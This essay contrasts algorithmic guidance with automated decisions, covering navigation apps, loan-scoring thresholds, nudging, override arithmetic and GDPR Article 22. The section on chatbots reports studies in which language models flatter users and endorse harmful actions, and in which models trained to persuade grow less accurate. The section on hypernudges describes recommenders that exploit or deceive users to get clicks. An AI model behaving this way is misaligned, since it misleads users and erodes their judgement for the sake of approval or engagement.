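# Algorithmic guidance and automated decisions: when steering is acceptable and when explanation, appeal and human accountability are owed

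## Steering a person and deciding about a person

Algorithmic guidance is output from a computer system that recommends an option, or makes one easier to take, while leaving the choice to the person who receives it. Map routes and film suggestions are examples. An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system settles without meaningful human involvement, such as a rejected loan application or a stopped benefit payment. The two often rely on similar software, which takes in data and produces a label, a ranking or a number. What happens next depends on who gets that output and what they can do with it. Companies and public bodies use such systems in lending, medicine, education and welfare, and people disagree about what those organisations owe to the people affected.

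Two ordinary cases show the difference. A driver types a destination into a navigation app, which displays a route. Someone else applies for a loan, and the lender turns her down because the score its software computed from her file is too low.

| | Driver and navigation app | Applicant and scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the output | The driver | The lender's staff, or only another program |
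| Who acts on it | The driver | The lender |
| Who bears the outcome | Mostly the driver | Mostly the applicant |
| What refusing the output costs | Usually a few minutes | The applicant has nothing to refuse; she can only try another lender |

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) analyses route planning and loan decisions by the roles people play. Operators give a system its inputs and receive its outputs, executors use those outputs to make decisions, and decision-subjects are the people affected by the decisions. In route planning, the paper assigns all three roles to the app user. In the loan case, it treats the applicant as the decision-subject and the senior employees who set the lending rules beforehand as the executors. Customer-facing staff are the operators, who tell the applicant the result but don't make the decision.

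Three plainer terms are enough for most purposes. The user is the person who receives a system's output and acts on it. The affected person bears the outcome and may also be the user. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to advise people or decide about them. In the loan case, the deployer is the lender.

### What it costs to say no

The driver's freedom to ignore the app would mean little if ignoring it were ruinous, so the last row of the table needs numbers. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, and counted 153 departures from the recommended route. The 53 trips with at least one departure took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the estimate for the recommended route. Trips with only one departure averaged about eight seconds longer, while eight trips with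 more than five departures ran almost 15 minutes over. These averages are rough because the sample is small, the spread is wide, and actual drive times are compared with estimates. The drivers' reasons for departing were sensible enough. They avoided narrow or badly lit streets, saw that the main road was clear, or found that the route led to a gate they could not pass.

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City. They found that when the app finds users a different route from their original one, they save an average of 12.5% of their travel time, or a little under four minutes on a half-hour drive. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings on busier roads.

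Most people who use a navigation app follow it most of the time. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021) reports on a questionnaire with 237 respondents. Among smartphone app users, 25% followed the suggested route on every trip and another 46% did so on at least 80% of trips. This does not show that drivers have lost the power to refuse. Users also wanted to save three to five minutes before they would accept a change of route, so they seem to weigh the advice rather than obey it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the navigation device as a model of help that leaves people free to choose.

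Route advice also affects people other than the driver, because thousands of drivers who take the same advice can fill somebody else's street. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) simulated the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 100% rerouting added morning traffic to about 7,000 kilometres of local road. Three quarters of that length received fewer than six additional vehicles, but 110 kilometres became newly congested. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found, in simulations of three cities, that high adoption of navigation services pushes vehicles onto fewer roads, which concentrates congestion and emissions there. Tomsett and colleagues list only the app user as a decision-subject in route planning, though by their definition the residents of those roads ought to count too.

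Route advice can also serve people other than the driver. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps favoured routes that avoided about 100 congested road segments per city, when the alternative took a similar time. Under 2% of trips got a different recommendation, and median speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. A driver on one of those trips probably lost very little, but she could not have seen from the screen that her route was chosen partly to ease the city's traffic.

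The applicant cannot ignore the score as a driver can ignore a suggested route, because the score is never offered to her as a suggestion. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may also use the model to set the amount, the interest rate and other terms, so even an approval can come with unfavorable terms that she had no part in choosing.

### From a file to a refusal

A scoring model starts with features, which are facts about the applicant in a form that a computer can process: income, existing debts, how promptly she has paid in the past. A learning algorithm goes through the records of earlier borrowers, whose loans ended in repayment or default, and fits a formula that turns features into an estimated probability. Call it $p$, the probability that this applicant will repay. (Many lenders use a score on some other scale, which does the same job if higher scores go with more reliable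 repayment.)

A probability settles nothing by itself. The lender also needs a threshold $t$, and grants the loan if $p$ is at least $t$. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, illustrate the choice of $t$ with a hypothetical bank that gains \$300 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses \$700 on a default. On those figures the expected profit from one loan is

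$$300p - 700(1-p) = 1000p - 700,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.7. A bank that cares about profit therefore sets its threshold at 0.7. A bank that wanted only to make as many correct predictions as possible would set it at 0.5.

Either way, it will lend to some people who default and turn away some who would have repaid. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores separate good and bad borrowers cleanly, which Wattenberg and colleagues say is rare.

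Suppose that 100 applicants each have $p = 0.65$ and that the estimates are accurate. If the bank lends to all of them, 65 repay and bring in \$19,500, while 35 default and cost \$24,500, so the bank loses \$5,000. It therefore refuses all 100, including the 65 who would have repaid, even though the model's estimates and the bank's arithmetic are correct. The threshold is based on the bank's costs, and the formula leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. The bank also won't learn which 65 would have repaid, because people who never got the loan have no chance to repay it.

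### One score, three arrangements

The model's output for one of those applicants is 0.65. With the same model, that number can be used to steer her or to decide about her, depending on where it is sent.

The score might go to her. Before applying anywhere, she looks it up in an app, which also shows that lenders of this sort usually want 0.7. She can pay off a card first, apply anyway, or not apply at all. As with the driver, the person using the advice is also the person it affects.

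The score might instead go to a bank employee. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives this as its example of a partly automated decision, in which a system assesses the customer's creditworthiness and an employee then decides whether to lend. The employee may see from the file that the applicant has just started a better job, and lend despite the score. An override is any such departure from the system's output, by a user or a reviewer. In cases like this, the output is advice to an official or employee about someone else. For the employee, the score is purely guidance because she can disregard it, but the applicant has no such choice.

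Alternatively, a program can compare the applicant's score of 0.65 with the threshold of 0.70 and send a refusal without anyone seeing the score. No human decides the individual case, but people at the bank chose the threshold for all applicants, perhaps months earlier.

The features, the formula and the 0.65 are the same in every arrangement, so an engineer could not tell from inspecting the model which arrangement it was part of.

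The middle arrangement is common well beyond banking. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and used their answers to develop a vocabulary that separates the steps. In their example, a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain is reduced (the outcome). Their usage is more helpful here than that of *Strengthening legal protection*, which calls the output itself a "decision". That works for discussing discrimination, because a biased score is a problem whoever reads it, but it would make the applicant's 0.65 a decision in all three arrangements, even the one where she ignores it.

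*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) also describes decision makers such as doctors, judges and loan officers as buffers who protect more vulnerable people from a system's recommendations. It calls those people decision subjects, a term that covers anyone subject to a decision by an AI system or by a person who uses one. A loan applicant is therefore a decision subject whether a bank employee or a program makes the decision, which seems right as far as the outcome goes. Evidence is needed to show whether the decision makers actually protect anyone, and the law has its own test for when a recommendation has become the decision.

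Some cases are hard to classify. Tomsett and colleagues report that they could not easily agree on who the executor is when a system advises a doctor. The doctor chooses among treatments and is professionally accountable for the choice, but a competent patient makes the final decision. If the doctor discusses the recommendation with the patient and the patient chooses, the system is closer to advising the person affected. If the patient is unconscious, the system is clearly advising the doctor about someone else.

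### Why levels of automation leave out the affected person

An older way to sort these systems is by how much the machine does on its own. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a well-known ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share the remote control of underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a human doing the whole task to the computer acting alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales that descend from it, including the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use.

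The newest scales cover AI agents, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web or writing documents on someone's behalf. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator who directs everything, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who signs off on risky steps, and an observer. Other scales are based on the agent's task performance or its role toward the user, according to the comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

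These scales all describe the relation between a machine and the person working with it. That was reasonable in the undersea case, because the manipulator arm picked up objects and its work didn't affect a third party. When a system is used to make decisions about a third party, its level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much she is affected. A landlord who has a program score prospective tenants but makes every choice himself is an operator, at the lowest level of autonomy, yet a family may lose a flat because of the score. If an agent sorts his holiday photographs overnight without supervision, it is at the highest level, but nobody else is affected.

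Under the TrustX framework, higher autonomy calls for stricter governance. This is plausible when the task is held fixed, since fewer people are in a position to catch a mistake, but it does not follow that low autonomy calls for little governance. Feng and colleagues state that their levels are meant to help developers decide how far an agent should run without its user, and the levels make sense for that purpose. Who bears the outcome needs to be asked separately. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, records whom the harm fell on (an individual, a group, society at large, an organisation or nature) separately from the people and companies involved with the system. Under its coding rules, the residents of a newly congested street would count as a group of persons.

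### What the applicant might ask for

If the applicant with the 0.65 writes to the bank, she could be asking for several different things, and the bank could grant one and refuse the rest.

An applicant who is refused a loan might want an explanation of the causes and reasons behind the result. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, states how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. For example, she would have got the loan if she had owed \$2,000 less. If she can pay off \$2,000, she also has recourse, meaning something she can change to get a better decision next time.

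If the debt was never hers, she wants contestation, which means challenging the decision already made as wrong or illegitimate, rather than advice about next time. Contestation needs an appeal, a procedure in which someone hears the challenge and can change the decision, and a reviewer, the person who checks the output. Reviewers may also check the output before a decision takes effect. All of these depend on accountability, the bank's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

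A driver whose app sends her down a slow road would hardly think to demand much explanation, appeal or accountability. The question is which automated guidance people may reasonably accept on those terms, and which automated decisions must come with an explanation, a way to challenge them and a person or body that answers for them. The hard case is likely to be the bank employee who sees a score on her screen and is free to disagree with it, but may never do so.

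## When a person can accept being steered

Most drivers see nothing wrong with an app that steers them. The best-known defence of that attitude comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. They call their position libertarian paternalism, which means arranging people's options so that they tend to choose what is good for them, while leaving every option open. A default, reminder or warning that works this way is a nudge.

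Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, begin with a company cafeteria whose director notices that the order of the food influences what people take. She could arrange it for her customers' good, arrange it at random, or arrange it so as to make them as obese as possible. The first is paternalistic, but hardly anyone would want her to do either of the others, and she coerces nobody by putting the fruit before the desserts. The argument has three premises:

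1. Somebody has to arrange the options, and the arrangement affects what people choose.
2. People make predictable mistakes about their own good, so some arrangements leave them better off than others.
3. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can depart from it cheaply.

If all three are true, a planner who picks the arrangement she thinks best for people helps some of them and blocks none.

*Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency* (Sunstein, 2016) counts a GPS device as a nudge that promotes agency. The device shows the driver how to reach a destination she picked, and she can ignore it without penalty. This is an easier case than the cafeteria. Sunstein says that a GPS helps even people who have no behavioural bias, so the second premise isn't needed. The driver also asked for help, while nobody in the cafeteria asked to be helped to eat less dessert. Conclusions about the GPS may therefore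 not apply to a nudge toward a goal that somebody else chose.

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, extends the argument to what he calls choice engines, which are tools, usually online, that use a person's answers about herself and her preferences to recommend what to choose. Someone who wants a laptop for under \$1,200 that weighs less than three pounds gets a short list. A choice engine for car buyers might label three models Good, Better and Best for a particular buyer, and count years of fuel costs along with the purchase price.

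His case for these engines starts from the failures of nudges that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about \$1 not to see them. An engine that identified the people who need help could leave everyone else alone.

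Choice engines vary in how strongly they steer people. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before a worker can pick a retirement plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid the plan altogether, which is no longer guidance.

### Some arrangement is unavoidable

It is hard to deny that some steering is unavoidable in a menu, a ballot or a retirement plan. An employer has to decide what happens to workers who never return the enrolment form, and a savings rate of zero is no more neutral than any other. The employer could avoid a default by requiring every worker to answer yes or no, but Thaler and Sunstein reply that this also influences enrolment. It produces more enrolment than asking people to opt in and less than asking them to opt out, and many workers would rather not have to choose.

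But the premise that some arrangement is inevitable supports less than it seems to. Thaler and Sunstein admit that moving the desserts to a separate place, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, goes beyond the inevitable. A critic in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a kind of framing, which people accept passively. The complaint has some force online. A video site has to show its videos in some order, but it doesn't have to compute a new order for each viewer from a record of what has held her attention. A company that does this needs a better reason than that some order was unavoidable.

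In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, a response to ten papers on nudging, Sunstein (2016) warns against arguing about nudges in general, because a fair complaint about defaults may not apply to reminders or warnings. That seems right, but it applies equally to defences of nudging. The fact that choices always have some structure, for example, does not show whether a particular nudge is acceptable.

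### People err predictably

In some areas the evidence is good. Thaler and Sunstein describe an experiment in which employees compared the retirement income they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own to the median portfolio. Sunstein also cites research which found that, after misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth between 16 and 39 cents of the purchase price.

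But he also reports that buyers adjust their choice of car when petrol prices change, which suggests that they pay attention to running costs. Vigorous efforts to inform them about fuel economy, he adds, have not changed their choices. So if a woman buys the car that uses more petrol, her purchase alone doesn't show whether she is short-sighted or just likes that car better.

A choice engine steers people toward what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases, so whoever builds it must first decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord in reply to Sunstein, makes this point. A person who eats sensibly all day and "falls apart" at ten in the evening may not agree with the builder's decision. Sunstein's standard is that nudges should make people better off as they themselves judge it. That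 standard is good, but an engine that mostly observes purchases and clicks has little access to those judgements.

Predictable mistakes also make people easier to exploit. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and got ten techniques, including showing the customer an even more expensive car first and adding a decoy that was slightly more expensive and less attractive than the car the dealer wanted to sell. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026) argues that personalisation is the main source of both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially exposed to the harms. *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025), the published version of Sunstein's 2024 draft, warns that the AI-powered engines giving advice could also show human biases, or new ones that nobody can anticipate.

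### Leaving is cheap

The claim to respect freedom depends on this premise. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that being able to opt out protects people against confused or ill-motivated planners, because they can reject what the planner prefers.

The most famous evidence for nudging raises a doubt about whether an easy opt-out protects people. In one study, automatic enrolment in a retirement plan raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%, although employees had the same information and the same freedom to choose under both schemes. For roughly 37 in every 100 employees, the result depended on which default the employer had set. Thaler and Sunstein offer two explanations. Employees may take the default as sensible advice, or they may put off the effort of changing it. If inertia is the main cause, an easy opt-out is a weak safeguard, because the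 people the default affects are the ones who don't get around to opting out.

Thaler and Sunstein also suggest choosing the default that fewer people opt out of, reasoning that those who stay are satisfied enough. But inertia could also keep people from opting out. For retirement plans, there is separate evidence that workers want to enrol. Where the employer matches contributions, most workers who have to sign up eventually do, so automatic enrolment probably just enrols them sooner. Without such evidence, the case for a default is much weaker.

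Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans where large majorities in both countries accepted a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted automatic registration as an organ donor or an automatic climate fee on flights. Sunstein interprets this to mean that people don't want planners to use their inertia against them when the result could be expensive or morally troubling to them.

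### Steering that learns from the person it steers

The cafeteria's layout is the same for everybody, and anyone can look at it. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for steering that lacks both features. Software uses data about one person to arrange what she sees, records how she responds, and rearranges it repeatedly. She can't compare her screen with other people's, and the pattern may change before she could learn to recognise it. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) takes up Yeung's worry that services may steer people, without their knowledge, according to desires that are not really their own.

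Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, show how this can happen without anybody intending harm. They describe a program that chooses an action $a$, such as recommending a video, when its environment is in state $s_i$. The environment includes the user. Each possible result $s_j$, such as a click, has a value $U$ that the designer has set. The program picks the action with the highest expected value,

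$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_{j} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j),$$

and uses the user's response to improve its estimate of the probabilities for the next round.

Suppose a program scores a click as 1 and anything else as 0. A viewer would click on a good documentary 20% of the time and on a misleading headline 30% of the time. The expected values are 0.2 and 0.3, so the program shows her the headline. The calculation leaves out whether she was glad afterwards. Burr and colleagues call the interaction cooperative if the value the designer sets matches what the user values, and say there is an element of competition to the degree that it doesn't. They list several ways such a program can influence the user, including offering her something she wants, exploiting her mental shortcuts, deceiving her (as with clickbait), and coercing her (as when she must watch an advertisement before she can go on).

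The viewer can close the page at any time. This limits what the program can gain from her, but it doesn't change what the program optimises for, and her refusals provide more data on what will keep her there next time.

Sunstein replies that nudges leave freedom of choice in place and that people always exercise their agency within some structure they didn't choose, so anyone worried about freedom should focus on mandates and bans. He agrees with the philosopher Chris Mills that a nudge threatens autonomy far less when opting out is easy and the nudge is public and transparent. He accepts that autonomy is at risk if the people who arrange the choices don't respect the chooser's own ends or seriously limit opting out. In *Brave New World?* he calls for updated consumer protection law, possibly including restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are plainly worse than others available.

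These replies concede a good deal by making the defence depend on transparency and respect for the user's ends. Critics of hypernudges can accept that defence and add that many online services fail its test. The dispute is then about facts that the user usually cannot see from her screen.

McCord's objection is broader because it would apply even to an honest and accurate engine. He relies on John Stuart Mill's remark that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who accepts good recommendations for a decade still has every option, but she may have lost the ability to judge when to refuse. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity, especially through personalisation. That answers a worry about coercion better than it answers McCord's. Sunstein offers a more useful reply elsewhere, where he argues that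 forcing people to choose when they would rather not is also paternalistic.

Not every lost skill matters, either. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out that a programmer who writes less code unaided may lose nothing important if she produces better code with assistance. They worry more about people losing control over their values and the ability to make decisions. McCord's argument seems strongest for the skills a person needs to notice when her adviser is wrong.

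### What real control requires

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a user is in control of automated guidance when

- she knows that the system is steering her, and roughly toward what;
- she can decline at low cost;
- she can change the goal;
- she keeps enough skill to judge the output;
- the system's objective serves her.

A person can have one of these without the others. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, while a language model biased for or against social media suggested text. Participants could decline any suggestion without penalty, yet their posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Most didn't notice the bias, so they didn't know they had a reason to decline. Only 10% noticed it when it agreed with what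 they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

The cost of declining can also come from outside the software. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may acquire the label of overprescriber, and then they risk their licences and even prosecution. On the screen it is only advice. (The patient has a separate complaint, since she never had the option of declining.)

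A recommender could let users change its goal by setting how much weight it gives to recent or popular items, or by showing them how varied their news has been and letting them change the filter. König supports such controls but thinks they demand a lot of users. To set a slider well, a user must know what the system measures and think about her own values in the system's terms, for example by putting a number on how much diversity she wants in her news. He suspects that this extends the habit of measuring and monitoring people that made the controls attractive in the first place. He also mentions research in which placebo controls, which did nothing, could increase users' satisfaction. Satisfaction therefore isn't evidence of control. It would be better to check whether moving the slider changes what the user gets in the direction she meant.

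Buijsman and colleagues attribute much of the problem with skill to missing signs of failure. A broken shovel looks broken, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient moved during a scan. But an AI system given an unfamiliar input often produces an answer that looks just like its good ones, and may assign it high confidence. Users then lack the cue to stop relying on the output and start thinking about it. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings when an input is unlike the training data, but acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

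The same paper argues for leaving people a task of their own. In research on self-driving cars, people who trusted the automation more took longer to react. When the system only adjusted the pressure in the pedal and nudged the steering wheel, so that the driver still had to drive, researchers didn't see reactions slow. In another study, students gave better comments on each other's work with an AI tool, then did significantly worse once it was removed. Buijsman and colleagues don't call this a lost skill, because the study didn't follow the students for long and they may never have acquired the skill.

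A user has the most trouble finding out for herself whether the objective serves her. König notes that regulators and civil society groups will have to do most of this testing.

The navigation app does fairly well on this list. The driver knows what the app is for, picks the destination, and can check the directions against the road she sees. Declining a suggested route typically adds a few minutes to her trip. The objective is mostly hers, except in experiments like the one in ten US cities that sent some drivers around congested segments for the sake of traffic as a whole. A feed that maximises clicks does well only on how easy it is to decline. How strictly the conditions should apply presumably depends on the stakes. Nobody needs to be able to audit a film suggestion, but the conditions should be stricter when a program gives medical or financial advice.

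### When deferring is reasonable

Control of this kind makes it safe to accept steering, but a person still has to decide when to follow the advice. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer for authority in general. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts his directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. He called this the normal justification thesis. *The Problem of Authority* (2006) adds an independence condition, which is that getting the matter right must be better than deciding it for oneself.

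A navigation app issues no orders, so the thesis applies to it only by analogy. A driver has reasons to arrive soon and safely. She has good grounds to defer to the app if following it serves those reasons better than working out the route herself, and if working it out herself isn't worth much to her. Whether someone has such grounds depends on the person and the subject. Raz thought that a villager who had spent his life beside a river might not be under the government's authority about navigating it, though he might be about other things. Similarly, a taxi driver could lack good grounds to defer to the app in her own district.

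The phrase "reasons that apply to her" excludes some systems that perform very well. A feed may predict clicks better than any human editor, but predicted clicks aren't reasons that apply to the viewer. The independence condition excludes other systems. Sunstein lists shavers, tennis racquets and romantic partners among the things a choice engine might help people choose. Hardly anything is lost by letting the engine choose a shaver, but most people would think something had gone wrong if it chose their partner, even if it chose well, because they care about making that choice themselves. The engine could still suggest people to meet.

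Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than be added to those reasons. Philosophers have recently asked whether the output of a reliable AI system should replace a person's own weighing in the same way. Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that it should not, because such systems are opaque and give few signs of failure. He thinks people should treat the output as one part of their total evidence, though it may carry a lot of weight. A small calculation helps show what each side gets right.

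### When to override

Take $N$ choices, each between two options, exactly one of which is right. A user follows the system except in $k$ cases, where she overrides it and takes the other option. Let $w$ be the share of those $k$ cases in which the system was wrong. Overriding corrects $kw$ errors, and it turns $k(1-w)$ right answers into wrong ones. Her accuracy changes by

$$\frac{kw - k(1-w)}{N} = \frac{k(2w-1)}{N},$$

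which is positive only if $w$ is above one half. So overriding raises accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

Suppose an app picks the faster of two routes on 90 trips out of 100. The driver overrides it on 20 trips because of a hunch, and her hunches are unrelated to whether the app is right. The app is wrong on about 2 of those 20, so she corrects 2 mistakes but takes the slower route on the other 18. She ends up with the faster route on about 74 trips instead of 90. Her judgement may be no worse than most people's, but she mostly used it when the app was already right.

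Now suppose that she overrides the app only when she has seen a barrier across a road on its route, which happens on 5 of the 100 trips. On 4 of these the road is still closed and the other route is faster, but on the fifth the road has reopened and the app's route is faster. Overriding therefore corrects 4 errors and causes 1, which takes her from 90 good trips to 93.

The app's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how strong her evidence has to be. Before she knows anything special about a trip, the odds that the app is wrong are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. To make an error more likely than not, her evidence has to be more than nine times as likely on trips when the app is wrong as on trips when it is right. The barrier easily meets this standard, because she saw one on 4 of the 10 trips when the app was wrong and on 1 of the 90 when it was right, a ratio of 36. For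 an app that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 99, so a mere feeling of doubt counts for less against a more accurate system.

It also matters whether the app already has her information. If the closure is in its map data, and it sends her down that road because the road reopens in five minutes, then she counts the barrier twice if she overrides the app because of it. The best reasons to override the system are facts it probably lacks. This view can roughly accommodate both Raz and Lange. A user who reweighs everything on every trip will override too often, so on ordinary trips the app's output should replace her guesses. But she needs to stay open to evidence from outside the system, because an app that is generally reliable can still send her down a closed road.

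The rule has limits. With more than two options, it isn't enough for the system to be wrong, because the user's own pick may be wrong as well. She gains only if she is right more often than the system in the cases she overrides. Costs can also be unequal. If a needless detour costs 3 minutes and driving up to a closed road costs 15, she should override whenever $15w$ is greater than $3(1-w)$, that is, when the chance that the app is wrong is above one in six. And some apparent overrides are really changes of goal. The drivers in Samson and Sumi's study who avoided badly lit streets weren't claiming to know a faster way. (An official who departs from a score about somebody else faces further questions, since another person bears the errors.)

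### Chatbots as advisers

A driver finds out within minutes whether the road was closed. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, an election or a career usually get no such feedback, and the chatbot can reply when they question its advice.

One danger is flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than human respondents did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it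 again. Training a model on users' approval is therefore likely to reward the behaviour that made the advice worse. Burr and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that pursue clicks.

On persuasion, the largest experiments I would set beside the hypernudge argument partly count against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people by packing the conversation with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So a chatbot may not need to know much about a person to persuade her, and she needs some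 way to check claims that come faster than she can look them up.

There is also evidence on the loss of judgement that worries McCord. Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students did 48% better on practice work when they had ChatGPT, but 17% worse on later exams without it. The loss on the exam largely disappeared with a version of the tool that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. That supports Buijsman and colleagues' view that much depends on which part of the task the person keeps. However, the students were learning mathematics, and the result may not carry over to adults who want an answer without learning the method.

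Experiments like these don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. The study did not follow users to see what happened to them. Even a rate this low could affect many people when a service has millions of users, and users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favourably than others.

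The arithmetic in the closed-road example also applies to flattery. Suppose a chatbot sides with a user in 90% of the quarrels where she is right and 80% of those where she is wrong. If she started out thinking she was equally likely to be right or wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence that she is right from 50% to about 53%. She should take its disagreement more seriously, because it raises the chance that she is wrong from 50% to about 67%.

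## When a recommendation becomes a decision

When a bank employee follows a bad score, the applicant goes without the loan. She may also lose the legal protections for automated decisions, because the bank can say that its employee decided and the score was only advice. EU law forbids automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, and a deployer that relies on an exception usually has to offer a human review. Neither rule applies when the score is only advice to an employee, though other rules, such as the ban on discrimination, still apply.

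Whether a decision counts as human or automated has to depend on what the person reviewing it actually does. Suppose a lender's program refuses everyone who scores below 0.70, and the lender then hires someone to look at each refusal on a screen and click to confirm it. Applicants get the same results as before. If the click counted as a human decision, the lender could avoid the duties attached to automated decisions just by hiring that person. But if no human step could ever count, the law would treat decisions as automated even when an employee studied every file, and the lender would have one less reason to pay for careful work.

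### What makes human involvement meaningful

Lawyers call it "meaningful human involvement" when an employee carefully reviews a recommendation rather than just clicking to accept it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, warned that a deployer cannot escape the rules by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. One could add a fourth requirement, enough time to do all this.

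- **Understanding.** The employee has to know what the score and the threshold stand for. If she takes 0.65 for a failing mark, she can't weigh it against anything.
- **Other information.** She has to look at something besides the score, such as a payslip from the applicant's new job. With only the number in front of her, she can agree with it or guess.
- **Authority.** She must be able to lend despite the score, in practice as well as on paper. The doctors who risk their licences when they depart from NarxCare's advice about opioids have this authority only in a thin sense. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view in a draft it put out for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft called for reviewers with genuine authority to overrule the system, who use it when warranted.
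- **Time.** An employee who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. Her job description may still give her full discretion.

It is tempting to measure all this by counting overrides. A reviewer who has never departed from the score in 10,000 cases looks like a rubber stamp, but if the score is very accurate, a careful reviewer would also agree with it most of the time. A better check is to compare what employees do with and without the score. Suppose they refuse 50 of 100 applicants when they see only the files, and 95 of 100 similar applicants when a low score is attached. The score then accounts for about 45 of the 95 refusals. This doesn't show that those 45 were mistakes, since the score may know better than the employees do. It does show that the employees aren't the ones producing those refusals. (Whether real reviewers catch a system's errors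 is a separate question, on which there are experiments.)

### Article 22

The European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, which a deployer can breach even if nobody invokes the right.

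The prohibition has three exceptions. A deployer may decide by automated means alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

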